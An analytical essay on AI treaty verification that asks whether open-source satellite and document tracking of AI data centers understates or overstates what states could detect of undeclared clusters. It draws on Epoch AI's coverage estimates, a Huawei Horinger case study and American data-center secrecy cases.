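# Do open-source results understate or overstate what states could detect of undeclared AI clusters?

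## What exactly is being compared?

AI companies train and run their most capable models on AI clusters, large groups of specialised chips joined by a fast network. A cluster usually sits in one data center, the building or group of buildings that supplies the chips with power and cooling. The largest data centers are among the biggest construction projects in the world. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* (2025), OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cost about $32 billion and need as much electricity as the city of Seattle. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a public database of such sites through open-source tracking, which means finding and measuring facilities from material anyone can obtain or buy, such as commercial satellite images, permits, company statements and news.

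Its success bears on arms control. If several states agreed to cap their AI computing, each would want to know whether the others were running more than they admitted. An appealing inference is that if outsiders could find these sites using satellite pictures they bought, intelligence agencies could find a site that a state was trying to hide, since they have better sensors as well as spies and intercepted messages.

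Several sources make versions of this inference. Epoch AI observes that the cooling equipment of large sites is clearly visible from orbit, and concludes that a project of this size would be substantially harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list remote sensing among the ways to detect undeclared data centers. As a precedent, they cite the Open Nuclear Network, a private group that used commercial images to reveal new tunnelling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows two AI sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and recommends imagery as one layer in checking future AI agreements.

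The locations of these sites were already known, though. The developer of the Emirati site had announced it, and analysts had known about Lop Nur for decades. Whether this record applies to a secret AI cluster depends on what is being compared and how the terms are defined.

### What an agreement would limit

Wasil and colleagues see an agreement mainly as a way out of a race that leaves developers too little time to build safeguards. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals, so it will probably hold back only if it can check that they do too. An agreement could, for example, cap the size of data centers, stop training runs above some amount of computation, or require safety tests before a company releases a model.

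Chips are the natural thing to count under any of these rules. Baker and colleagues point out that electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up very little physical space. They set the scale of concern at thousands of high-end chips working for several months, but note that leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025, so a workable threshold could be much higher. The threshold matters because a violator who needs 200,000 chips has far more to hide than one who needs 5,000.

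An agreement of this kind would require states to declare their large clusters. An undeclared cluster is one that a state was required to declare but did not. The plainest case is a secret site, such as a bunker in a mountain. A state could also leave the building in full view and call it a warehouse or an ordinary data center, or declare a large AI data center but omit one hall of chips. Baker and colleagues treat clusters inside known data centers as a separate problem from standalone ones. That distinction makes sense because an analyst who already has the address gains nothing from a wider search and needs some way to see inside the building.

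A state might also spread its chips over many modest sites and link them. Whether that network counts as one cluster depends on the definition. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they have a common owner or operator and are near each other, with 10 km as a rule of thumb. Baker and colleagues count chips in many locations as a single cluster if one body controls them, which they acknowledge is unconventional. A treaty that counted each building separately would miss such a network. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), an essay written with James McKeon on what AI can learn from nuclear arms control, calls work on definitions annoying and critical, which seems about right.

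A state could commit a serious violation without an undeclared cluster, by accurately declaring a cluster and then training a forbidden model on it. Searching for sites would not catch this because the site is already declared, so the record of open-source tracking has no bearing on it.

### Who searches, and for what

A state can use every open source that a civilian can, along with its national technical means, a phrase that writers on AI use in two senses. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) uses the traditional sense, which covers technologies that a state owns and uses to check compliance from a distance, such as satellites, radar and sensors that detect nuclear tests. Wasil and colleagues include anything a state can do without the suspect's permission, including using whistleblowers, customs records and financial intelligence and monitoring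 electricity use. The meaning of a claim that "national technical means" can find a hidden data center therefore depends on which sense the writer intends. The narrow sense is more useful here because it separates detection by machines from information supplied by people.

Human sources are a separate kind of intelligence. Baker lists whistleblowers, spies and "loose-lipped accomplices". The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) names AI researchers, data center operators, air-conditioning technicians and hardware vendors as people who could expose an undeclared facility in interviews. Signals intelligence means intercepting communications and other electronic emissions. Cyber intelligence, which is closely related, means getting into the other side's computers.

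*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares how eight sets of proposals for AI treaties would look for hidden capacity. Six would use satellites and four would use human intelligence or interviews, but only two include cyber or signals intelligence. The proposals therefore rely most on a tool that civilians already have in a commercial version and rarely on one that belongs to states, which may partly explain why civilian successes weigh so heavily in the debate.

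Any search for AI clusters, by a state or by open-source analysts, involves two tasks. Discovery means learning that a site exists and where it is. Characterisation means working out what a known site contains, how large it is and what it is used for. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the common yardstick for AI computing, based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and data on chips. This is characterisation of a Chinese site, and it does not show how well the same analysts could discover a Chinese campus that nobody had ever mentioned.

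Discovery usually starts from a tip, an analyst's first piece of information about where to look. For example, Epoch AI first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from a newspaper report, according to its *Methodology*.

Critics and enthusiasts of satellite imagery sometimes argue about different tasks, detecting a site and characterising it. The Federation of American Scientists study cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they draw. This criticism concerns characterisation, and it could be correct even if images were excellent for spotting new construction. It might also matter less under a treaty. Some arms control agreements allow challenge inspections, which are on-site visits to places the inspected state did not declare. Inspectors inside a building can count the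 chips, but they still need to know which building to ask for.

### Four kinds of search

The difficulty of a search depends largely on who is looking and how the builder behaves. An open builder makes no effort to avoid detection, whether or not it advertises the site. A concealing builder accepts extra cost or delay so that others miss the site or mistake it for something else. Real builders fall between these extremes, but the extremes make the dispute easier to understand.

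| | Open builder | Concealing builder |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians search | Almost all the public evidence on AI clusters | Hardly any evidence on AI clusters; some from other fields, such as nuclear sites |
| A state searches | At least as easy as for civilians, but agencies publish little | The treaty question; hardly any public evidence on AI clusters |

Most of what anyone outside government knows about finding AI clusters belongs in the top left cell. The builders there are mainly American companies that file permits because the law requires it and issue press releases to please investors. Even so, Epoch AI estimated in early December 2026 that its database's coverage, the share of all AI computing capacity it accounts for, was only 46%.

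The treaty question belongs in the bottom right, where there is little public evidence. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines a commonly suggested way to evade a treaty, and starts from the premise that nobody had seriously investigated whether such sites could be detected. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies "develop and operationalize unilateral means of AI compute monitoring". This suggests that agencies don't yet have a working capability, though they may have more than they admit. There is also some historical evidence from outside AI. For example, Baker recounts that the early nuclear inspection system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities.

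It is safe to assume that moving down a column of the table cannot make detection harder, because an agency can read the civilian database and buy the same pictures, and that moving right does make it harder, because otherwise the builder would not have bothered to hide the cluster. The dispute is about the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where these two effects work against each other.

A little arithmetic makes this exact. Detection probability is the chance that a search of a given kind finds a site that is really there. Call the civilians' chance against an open builder *p*, their chance against a concealing builder *q*, and a state's chance against a concealing builder *s*. Then

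*s* − *p* = (*s* − *q*) − (*p* − *q*).

The comparison is between how well civilians detect visible sites and how well states could detect hidden ones. Open-source results understate state ability if states' better means improve detection of hidden sites by more than hiding reduces civilian detection. They overstate it if the reduction is larger.

Suppose, for illustration, that civilians find 90 of every 100 large sites when builders are open and would find 20 if builders hid them. A state that found 60 of the hidden sites would do three times as well as civilians at the same task, but the civilian record would still overstate its ability by 30 sites in every 100. The record would understate state ability only if the state found more than 90 of the hidden sites. Having far better tools than civilians is therefore not enough to show that open-source results understate what states could detect.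 The more sites civilians find when builders are open, the less room there is for their results to understate state ability.

The comparison also has to hold other things equal, above all the size of the site and the time allowed for detection. Wasil and colleagues want warning before the violator gains any meaningful advantage, so a database that picks up a campus a year after it opens does not meet their standard. The consequences of a false alarm, in which a site is wrongly judged to be a violation, also differ. A civilian database has to make a correction, while a government that makes the same mistake in public has accused another state of breaking a treaty.

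If the civilian record overstates what agencies can do, governments that trust it may sign an agreement they cannot police. If it understates what agencies can do, they may turn down one that would have worked. Panda warns that uncertainty about an adversary's capabilities drives governments towards worst-case thinking, which is harmful in itself.

### The two arguments

Those who think open-source results understate state ability argue that an agency can do whatever a civilian can, and also has its own satellites, intercepted messages and informants. They think builders' openness mostly saved the civilians time, because a large cluster has physical signs that give it away. Epoch AI explains that chips packed this densely produce so much heat that the cooling equipment has to stand outside. That remains true if the builder stops issuing press releases. Hiding a cluster also creates new risks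 of exposure. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that puts a data center under water to escape satellites. It may have to hire one of the few companies with the experience, any of which could include an informant. Advanced AI also takes a lot of people. The same researchers count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini, not including construction crews and suppliers. On this view, if outsiders got this far with pictures and press cuttings, services that have spent decades uncovering other states' secrets should get further, so the civilian record is a minimum.

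The opposing argument is that civilians did well because builders did little to stop them. Epoch AI finds its sites through company announcements, news outlets, social media posts and other people's databases, and a government set on breaking a treaty would try to shut off all of these. The record contains sites that somebody was willing to talk about, so a deliberate violation would be missing from it almost by definition. Baker and colleagues reason that a violator will take whichever route carries the lowest chance of detection. A good average detection rate across commercial campuses therefore reveals little about the one site that a capable state designed to escape notice, perhaps underground or inside a plausible factory. That state could also confine the secret to a small group of vetted people and keep them under surveillance. States searching for such a site have tools that civilians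 lack, but Wasil and colleagues, who recommend national technical means as a starting point, concede that they are of limited use against concerted attempts at concealment. On this argument, the civilian record comes from the easiest version of the task, and treating it as a floor on what states could detect assumes that hidden sites will look much like the visible ones.

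## How do open-source analysts find AI clusters, and how many do they miss?

How useful open-source findings are as a guide to hidden sites depends on how much the analysts already knew when they started looking. Epoch AI describes its work as a pipeline of discovery, research and analysis, and it publishes enough examples for readers to follow a site from the first rumour to the final estimate.

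### From a tip to an address

Epoch AI's analysts get tips from public announcements, news, other people's databases and their own older research. They already had OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in the database now called *GPU clusters*, which they had compiled from reports on model training, news articles, press releases and web searches. Aterio, an outside data provider, had reported another Texas site, Goodnight.

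A tip often gives no more than a city or a county. The analysts then search the area by hand, using Google Earth and free images from Sentinel-2, a European satellite. In the most detailed example, Amazon's site in Mississippi, they read that some of the company's data centers were in Madison County, looked at images of the county and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They compared buildings that could be data centers with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana, and the buildings matched. Because they knew the owner, the county and the owner's usual design, this was far easier than searching the whole state for a building of unknown design and ownership.

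When a search of published images fails, the analysts use AI tools to look for documents, often a permit, that give a more precise address. So even the last step of locating a site may depend on such documents.

Some finds are accidental. While looking for one of the buildings of Meta's Prometheus data center in the New Albany Business Park in Ohio, the analysts came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch AI notes that many new American sites cluster near major power infrastructure and fibre networks, so one known site is a reasonable lead to others.

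### What images, permits and statements add

Once they have an address, the analysts buy high-resolution images or pay a satellite operator to take new ones. Epoch AI relies on three visible features which, in combination, separate a modern AI data center from a warehouse or a factory:

- Cooling equipment, which appears as rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof.
- Backup generators, usually diesel, which appear as a row of long boxes beside the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks. They keep the chips running if the main power source fails.
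- A substation, which passes electricity from the grid to the site. Nearly every large data center connects to the grid at some point, including those that start out on their own gas turbines.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, a building of the same size with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

Any of these features can be missing from a picture. Chinese builders often put the substation inside a plain rectangular building, and some in the United Arab Emirates do the same because of the heat. Water-cooled chillers generally sit indoors. The hardest case is the standard building used by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, which has no obvious cooling fans outside and can still house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips draw more power in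 less space, which is plausible. But the design lacks the feature analysts depend on most, and Amazon, one of the largest owners of AI chips, presumably chose it for ordinary commercial reasons and not to hide anything.

Permits provide some of the missing information. Diesel generators pollute, so an American builder normally needs an air quality permit, and the published application may give the number and power of the generators, the planned buildings and the owner's name. Companies also disclose a lot voluntarily. Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, put the site's power capacity and number of chips in its 2024 impact report, and Elon Musk has posted several times about the two Colossus data centers of his AI company, xAI. The analysts sometimes use video and thermal images from drones to judge whether a site is running.

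Analysts estimate a site's computing capacity by counting and measuring its cooling units. From these they work out how much heat the site can remove, and therefore roughly how much power its computers draw. They then divide that power by the power draw of the chip the owner most likely bought.

Analysts can estimate a site's power well, as at Abilene, where six separate sources put each building between 139 and 190 megawatts (MW). But the estimates can be badly wrong if analysts misread the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size. Even a perfect estimate of the hardware may not show who uses it, because AI companies rent capacity from cloud firms under deals that are often secret.

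### Which tip came first?

Analysts and journalists rarely publish how they first learned of a site. Four of the six cases below come from Epoch AI's description of its method. The fifth comes from Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, and the sixth comes from the Federation of American Scientists.

| Site | First clue | Kind of tip |
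|---|---|---|
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | Entry in Epoch AI's older database | Earlier public reports |
| Goodnight, Texas | Report by Aterio | Outside database |
| Amazon, Madison County, Mississippi | *New York Times* story | News |
| Amazon and Microsoft, New Albany, Ohio | Search for a Meta building nearby | Chance find beside a known site |
| State-owned data center, Yiwu County, Xinjiang | Investment documents, tenders and filings | Official paperwork |
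| Khazna data center, Ajman, United Arab Emirates | Developer's announcement | Company statement |

None of the six began with images alone. New Albany comes closest. The analysts seem to have spotted the buildings there before reading about them, but they were looking at that business park only because Meta was known to be building in it.

Six cases are a small sample, and Epoch AI chose four of them to illustrate a method. Epoch also lists satellite imagery among its ways of finding sites and is using it more, so it may have found others that way without writing about them. Still, the pattern fits the rest of the field. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), an inventory of the largest American sites, started from vendors' address records and then used images to check that each location had a building that could reasonably be a data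 center.

The Yiwu County plans in the table involved about 80,500 Nvidia chips that American export rules kept out of China. The builder therefore had a reason to be discreet, but the project still produced tenders and filings. Those documents do not establish that the chips ever arrived.

Analysts can also find documents about a project before there is anything to photograph. According to Cleanview's timeline of the Goodnight project, Crusoe submitted tax documents containing building designs to Armstrong County in August 2024, nine months before construction began in May 2025. Google did not announce that it was building a data center in the county until November 2025.

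The Federation of American Scientists found an archived image of the Ajman site from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project. It shows two fenced yards with vehicles and some white storage units. Someone who knows what Khazna built there can recognise the start of a 100 MW data center, but at the time it would have looked like an ordinary building site, with a housing development going up to the east.

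The study concludes that satellite pictures of this kind are "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch". Recent high-resolution images are expensive, a finished site changes little from month to month, and even very large data centers may look too generic to pick out unless an analyst already knows where they are. Smaller ones can occupy ordinary commercial buildings. The study's author worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two sources are not independent, but a contributor has no evident reason to understate the method's usefulness.

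Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) takes a different view, that cooling equipment is a key part of what makes large data centers discoverable because it is hard to hide. The two positions are easier to reconcile once the search area is specified. Rooftop fans are a good clue when searching one county or business park, but much less help when searching a country. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices for commercial images that start at about $15 per square kilometre, so a single pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometres would cost about $144 million, and analysts would then have to examine the images. Sentinel-2 images of the same area are free, but their ten-metre pixels are detailed enough to show cleared land and not what the builder intends to put on it.

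Automation might change this. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip and data center industries, already uses software to read satellite images, according to its *Datacenter Industry Model*, but it does so to speed up estimates of the size and progress of facilities it tracks. The Federation of American Scientists regards automated detection of unknown sites as mostly conceptual for now, since it would need many training images and a reliable way to tell data centers from other industrial buildings.

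In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain says cooling is "a very useful clue for figuring out the power consumption". Fans therefore help analysts estimate a building's power use once they have found it. The headline's "hidden" overstates the secrecy of the article's main examples, since Meta's chief executive has promoted Prometheus and Musk has tweeted about Colossus 2.

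Pictures are much more useful for checking what builders claim. In April 2025 Khazna reported that Ajman's steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork neared completion only around August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The xAI case in Memphis is clearer. Local authorities had offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at the Colossus site, and by April 2025 photographs from a chartered aircraft showed 35. After a public outcry, xAI began removing the extra ones. Of all the civilian cases, this one most resembles catching a treaty violation, but the people who caught it already knew the site's address and had a written limit to check against.

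### What the coverage figure measures

Epoch AI estimates how much its database of AI sites misses by comparing it with chip sales. It divides the computing capacity of the chips it believes are running at the listed sites by the capacity of all the AI chips that manufacturers have sold. When the database opened in November 2025, it held 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15% of the 15 million delivered worldwide.

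*Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis from June 2026, puts the sites' operational capacity at 5.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026, or 26% of the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025. The dates differ because Epoch AI assumes that a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation.

*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that in July 2026 Epoch AI's database still covered about 27% of the world's AI computing, with more than 60 sites. By mid-September the share was 44%, with 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Some of the rise may come from listed sites filling up with chips, but much of it is probably just more work by Epoch AI, which was enlarging the project, since data centers did not become easier to see over the summer. Epoch AI's latest estimate, from December 3, 2026, is 46%, with a 90% interval from 30%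 to 79%, so anywhere from 21% to 70% of the world's AI computing could lie outside the database.

The estimated share of AI clusters that analysts miss depends mostly on the estimated total, and counting buildings would not have supplied that total. Yglesias (2026), in *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers*, describes abandoning an article because he could find no source for how many data centers were built in the United States in 2025 compared with earlier years. Worldwide, Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that between 335 and 1,325 data centers drew more than 10 MW, which is about the power that 10,000 H100s need. *How to Catch a GPU* cites this range along with their warning that it is probably too low.

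Chips are easier to count than sites because few companies design them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and draws on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press. Every chip sold is somewhere, so the difference between chips sold and chips at listed sites is computing capacity that the list of sites is missing. If Epoch AI underestimates sales, its list looks more complete than it is. The sales total also depends on how much sellers disclose, much as the list depends on builders. Epoch AI does not explicitly model chips smuggled into mainland China when it estimates who owns them.

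The coverage estimate is too imprecise to reveal a secret cluster of 200,000 H100-equivalents built from chips in the sales record. That cluster would hold 1% of the 20.2 million sold by the end of 2025, and the estimate's interval runs from 30% to 79%. A secret cluster built from chips that never entered the sales record would not change the estimate at all, because its chips would be in neither the numerator nor the denominator.

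### Why 46% is not a detection probability

The 46% coverage figure is a share of chips, not sites, so it is not the chance that open-source analysts find a given site. Suppose the world had ten clusters of 500,000 H100-equivalents and 500 clusters of 10,000, so that each group held five million. Analysts who listed only the ten large clusters would have 50% coverage but would have found 2% of the sites. If a treaty capped clusters at 200,000 chips, they would have missed no violators, but under a cap of 5,000 they would have missed 500.

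Epoch AI also chose to leave out much of what its database lacks. It mostly looks for the largest sites first, so it expects few unlisted data centers to be bigger than those it has found. It generally excludes data centers that began operating before 2024, and it adds planned ones only after construction has started and completion looks likely. Five American states account for 36 of the 96 sites it covers, although it includes smaller sites abroad to improve global balance. A cluster from 2022 that every specialist knows about can therefore count as uncovered. In this respect, the coverage figure understates what the same people could find if they tried to find everything.

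Coverage can also overstate how well analysts would find undeclared clusters, because owners announced many of the sites in the database. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. A database that located every chip owned by these five publicly traded companies would cover 71% of capacity without including any cluster its owner wanted to hide.

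So 46% is not an estimate of *p*, the civilians' chance of finding a site whose builder is open, and nobody seems to have measured *p*. Analysts could try the method ecologists use to count animals, which compares two catches. If one list had 100 sites, another had 80 and they shared 60, the estimated total would be about 100 × 80 / 60, or 133. This works only if a site's presence on one list doesn't make it more likely to be on the other. Lists of data centers draw on the same press releases and newspapers, so the estimate would be too low, and a site that nobody had ever written about would not affect it.

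Epoch AI says it is likely to miss data centers so obscure that no news, rumour or database mentions them. It is also likely to miss sites below 100 MW, which are each too small to attract much attention but could add up to a significant amount of computing. Permits may not be online in other countries or in parts of the United States.

Analysts can also list a data center without knowing that it is an AI cluster. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, compiled a global inventory of 9,946 data centers of all kinds from almost 15,000 web pages. They found enough site-level evidence of AI use for 181. They treated sites without evidence as unresolved rather than free of AI chips, and trained a model on features such as power capacity and cooling to identify other likely AI sites. This is a problem for a treaty because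 a cluster passed off as an ordinary data center could be one of the unresolved entries.

### China

Most of the doubt about coverage concerns China, which had three of the 86 sites in September. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of Epoch AI's data, attributes the low number to the limits of what open sources can verify. That is probably only part of the explanation. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes a broad search of China's main data center hubs that found only two other sites judged likely to match Huawei's. Epoch AI prioritizes large sites, which also keeps smaller Chinese ones out.

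SemiAnalysis tracks much smaller facilities. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, September 2026) introduced a model that covers more than 1,000 Chinese facilities belonging to over 60 operators, with a combined capacity of more than 24 GW. That total excludes about 20 GW of projects with delivery dates and another 30 GW that companies have only announced. SemiAnalysis counts 56 GW in the United States.

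Everlyn and colleagues explain why outsiders had not measured this capacity, and none of their reasons involves the kind of secrecy that matters for a treaty. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of the delivered capacity, but it is a private company that files no annual report with American regulators, and it rents nearly all of its space. Several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and most of the documents are in Chinese. A firm with paying customers and staff who read the sources went from knowing almost nothing to having a building-by-building list, which suggests that China's small share of the public databases is due to lack of effort at least as much as concealment.

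The SemiAnalysis model counts data centers of every kind, and its separate layer for AI capacity is still to come, so the 24 GW figure can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's 15.1 GW of AI sites worldwide. SemiAnalysis sells the model, which makes it hard for outsiders to check. The model's list of 1,000 facilities also doesn't show how many it misses.

Estimating how much analysts miss would require a reliable total for China, and the available totals are poor. Everlyn and colleagues point out that published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ 15-fold. For AI chips alone, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses demand for AI services to estimate a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents, rising to 2.8 million if the chips are busy only a fifth of the time. A newly found cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be 18% of the lower total and less than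 4% of the higher one.

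## How much of this would still work if the builder wanted to hide?

One way to test whether open-source results overstate what states could detect is to take a civilian estimate, remove everything the builder or its government supplied, and see what remains. Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia is a good test case because Epoch AI published its evidence almost building by building, and doubts about open sources are greatest for China.

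### Horinger without Huawei's help

The table lists the inputs to Epoch AI's account of the campus, taken from the study by Cottier and Bye and the site's entry in Epoch AI's directory. "Physical" means visible in a satellite image. "Given" means the information came from Huawei, local officials or reports about their plans.

| Input | What analysts used it for | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Demolished villages and cleared land | Boundaries of the site, start of work | Physical |
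| Building shells, generators, paving | Number of buildings and how complete they are | Physical |
| Cooling towers and chillers | Power capacity | Physical |
| Coloured "ghosts" on cooling fans, a sign of motion | Whether a building is running | Physical |
| Water vapour above cooling towers | Whether a building is running | Physical |
| Parked cars | Whether a building is running | Physical |
| Official ceremony in October 2023 | Start and nature of the project | Given |
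| Huawei's documents about its servers | Use for AI | Given |
| Reported rack occupancy of about 76% in the surrounding zone | Share of the power capacity in use | Given |
| Huawei's ownership, with estimates of its chip sales | Type of chip | Given, in part through analysts' estimates |
| Huawei's performance figures | Conversion to H100-equivalents | Given |
| Completion filing for a fourth AI building | Likely opening date | Given |
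| Reported capacity of 100,000 chips in a further building | Growth up to 2028 | Given |

The physical evidence only lets the analysts estimate electrical power. Epoch AI's cooling model gives 286 MW of power for computing in the four finished buildings that have dense cooling. Applying the reported occupancy rate gives 170 MW for the three buildings already running. Epoch AI then assumes that Huawei filled each building with the Ascend chips it was selling about four months before the building opened, for a total of roughly 105,000 of the 910C model and 8,000 of the older 910B. Huawei's disclosures put a 910C at about 0.76 of an H100. Even with Huawei's help, the estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents has a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000, an almost fourfold range.

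If Huawei and the local government had published nothing, an analyst who already had the coordinates could still map the campus, count the buildings, estimate their power and tell which were running. All three zones contain nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers, and one has no cooling equipment that Cottier and Bye could make out. They excluded that zone because modern AI servers tend to draw more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, and so need more cooling. Images can therefore separate halls that could hold many AI chips from halls that probably don't, but they can't separate AI chips from some other dense computing, such as a scientific supercomputer. Huawei's documents made that distinction possible by describing servers designed mainly for training and running large models. Even what the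 images do show about use depends on cooling equipment, which a builder who wanted to hide would try to disguise or move.

Finding the coordinates of a hidden cluster is harder. Cottier and Bye searched China's major data center hubs, which the Chinese government openly identifies. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* describes the state's East Data West Compute plan, which channels investment into ten hubs, including one in Inner Mongolia. A state hiding a cluster could build it elsewhere, where cleared land and demolished villages might be for a factory or a housing estate. At Horinger, 16 months passed between the start of clearing and the first image in Epoch AI's timeline that shows a finished building, and for much of that time there would have been little cooling equipment to see.

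The estimate of computing capacity would suffer most. Epoch AI has not published a version without the given inputs, but its figures allow a rough one:

- **Occupancy.** Analysts would have to allow for full buildings. That raises the three running buildings from 170 MW to about 224 MW, and the estimate to about 107,000 H100-equivalents.
- **Chip type.** Without the owner's name, they could not assume Ascend chips. Nvidia's B200 does the work of about 2.5 H100s. If each one needs 2 kW, counting its share of the server and network, then 224 MW would run 112,000 of them, or 280,000 H100-equivalents.
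- **Error in the power estimate.** According to Epoch AI, its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. An error of that size takes the upper end to about 390,000.

The low estimate is about 38,000, assuming the halls are half full of Ascend chips and the error is the same size in the other direction. If the halls held some other kind of computer, the figure would be zero.

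Combining the extremes like this exaggerates the spread. The top figure would require about 157,000 restricted Nvidia chips at one site, while *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's older database, cites an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled in more than 100,000 AI chips of all kinds in 2024. Analysts would also still have some of the given inputs if a state hid the site, because estimates of Huawei's total sales don't depend on any one site. But those estimates help at Horinger only because analysts know that Huawei owns it.

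How much the wider range matters depends on the agreement's limit. If a treaty required states to declare clusters above 5,000 chips and the state had not declared Horinger, the images alone would justify suspicion. If the limit were 200,000 H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's published range would put the site below it, but the range estimated without the given inputs would not settle whether it was.

Dates would become less certain too. Epoch AI's timeline has no entry between June 11, 2025 and March 5, 2026, so a building could have started up and run for months before the next picture. The fourth AI building looked complete from outside in June 2026 but showed no sign of operating. A local government announcement of its completion filing, dated around September 23, let Epoch AI project an opening in December. Without the filing, analysts would have had to keep buying images until the fans were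 running. The forecast for 2028 depends even more on what officials and Huawei disclosed. Images show one more building under construction, but the number and type of chips planned for it come from reports.

The cooling model also depends partly on open builders. Epoch AI derived it from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then adjusted it against sites where it had other evidence. For one building at Google's data center in Omaha, the model gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. That calibration would carry over to a secret site that used ordinary equipment, because a fan of a given size moves about as much heat in any country. It would be much less reliable for a builder that chose unusual equipment to mislead observers.

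### American secrecy as a partial trial

One reply is that builders already keep secrets and outsiders find their sites anyway. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes an NBC News review of more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states. In most cases, local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and worked with what appeared to be shell companies, which conceal who is behind a project. A study led by Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, found such agreements in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers, and he thinks that is probably an undercount.

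In Mason County, Kentucky, a man who would not give his name offered a farmer $10 million for 250 acres on behalf of an unnamed "Fortune 100 company". Some agreements required local governments to disclose as little as the law allowed and to warn the company before releasing records. In Minnesota, according to an advocacy group that sued over several projects, cities often left the words "data center" out of their environmental reviews and used a process meant for smaller projects such as strip malls. That comes close to a state passing off an undeclared cluster as an ordinary building.

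All of these projects came to light, though some details took much longer than others:

| Project | How it surfaced | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|
| Mason County, Kentucky | Offers to 20 landowners, then a public meeting five months after the farmer refused; a utility's records showed a request for 2.2 GW by 2031 | The company's name, as of October 2025 |
| Project Blue, near Tucson, Arizona | A leak to a local news outlet; a county memo named Amazon Web Services | The owner, until late in the process |
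| Project Cumulus, Saint Charles, Missouri | A proposal filed through a little-known company | The company behind it, which withdrew unnamed |
| Farmington, Minnesota | The local planning process | That it was a data center, for the first six months |

In these cases the location was hard to hide because somebody had to buy the land. The purpose stayed secret for some months, and the owner's identity stayed secret longest. Open-source analysts use the owner's identity to infer the type of chip, so a secretive American company could make their estimates of computing capacity less accurate without hiding any buildings.

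Journalists can only review proposals they know about, so their sample excludes any project that stayed secret. The record seems to suggest that builders can't keep large sites quiet, but it would look the same whether companies had hidden no projects or a dozen. Very large sites need so much land and electricity that a dozen hidden ones is unlikely, but the review can't establish that.

This experience may also not carry over to a state breaking a treaty. These companies wanted to keep their plans from competitors and neighbours until they were ready to announce them. They did not need to hide a finished building for years, and the review gives no sign that any of them changed a building's design for secrecy. They also worked under laws they did not write. Kentucky officials used a public records exemption for undisclosed business locations to refuse requests from a resident and from NBC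 News, but the power cooperative's records still revealed the 2.2 GW request. A national government could classify the grid connection, cancel the public meeting and exempt the site from environmental review.

People who talked faced small penalties. When Matt Heinz, a county supervisor in Arizona, spoke to a newspaper about Project Blue, a developer's spokesperson called and accused him of breaking an agreement that he hadn't realised covered him. Opponents in Mason County ran a Facebook group with 1,500 members. A state that treated a site as a military secret could threaten people with prison for speaking to a newspaper or running such a group.

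Such a state would still have some difficulty hiding a site. It would need land and power, and landowners, utility engineers and builders would know that something large was going up. The American cases still show how many outsiders a big site involves, but they are poor evidence of whether any of those outsiders would become human sources for a foreign government, because the residents in those cases could go to the press.

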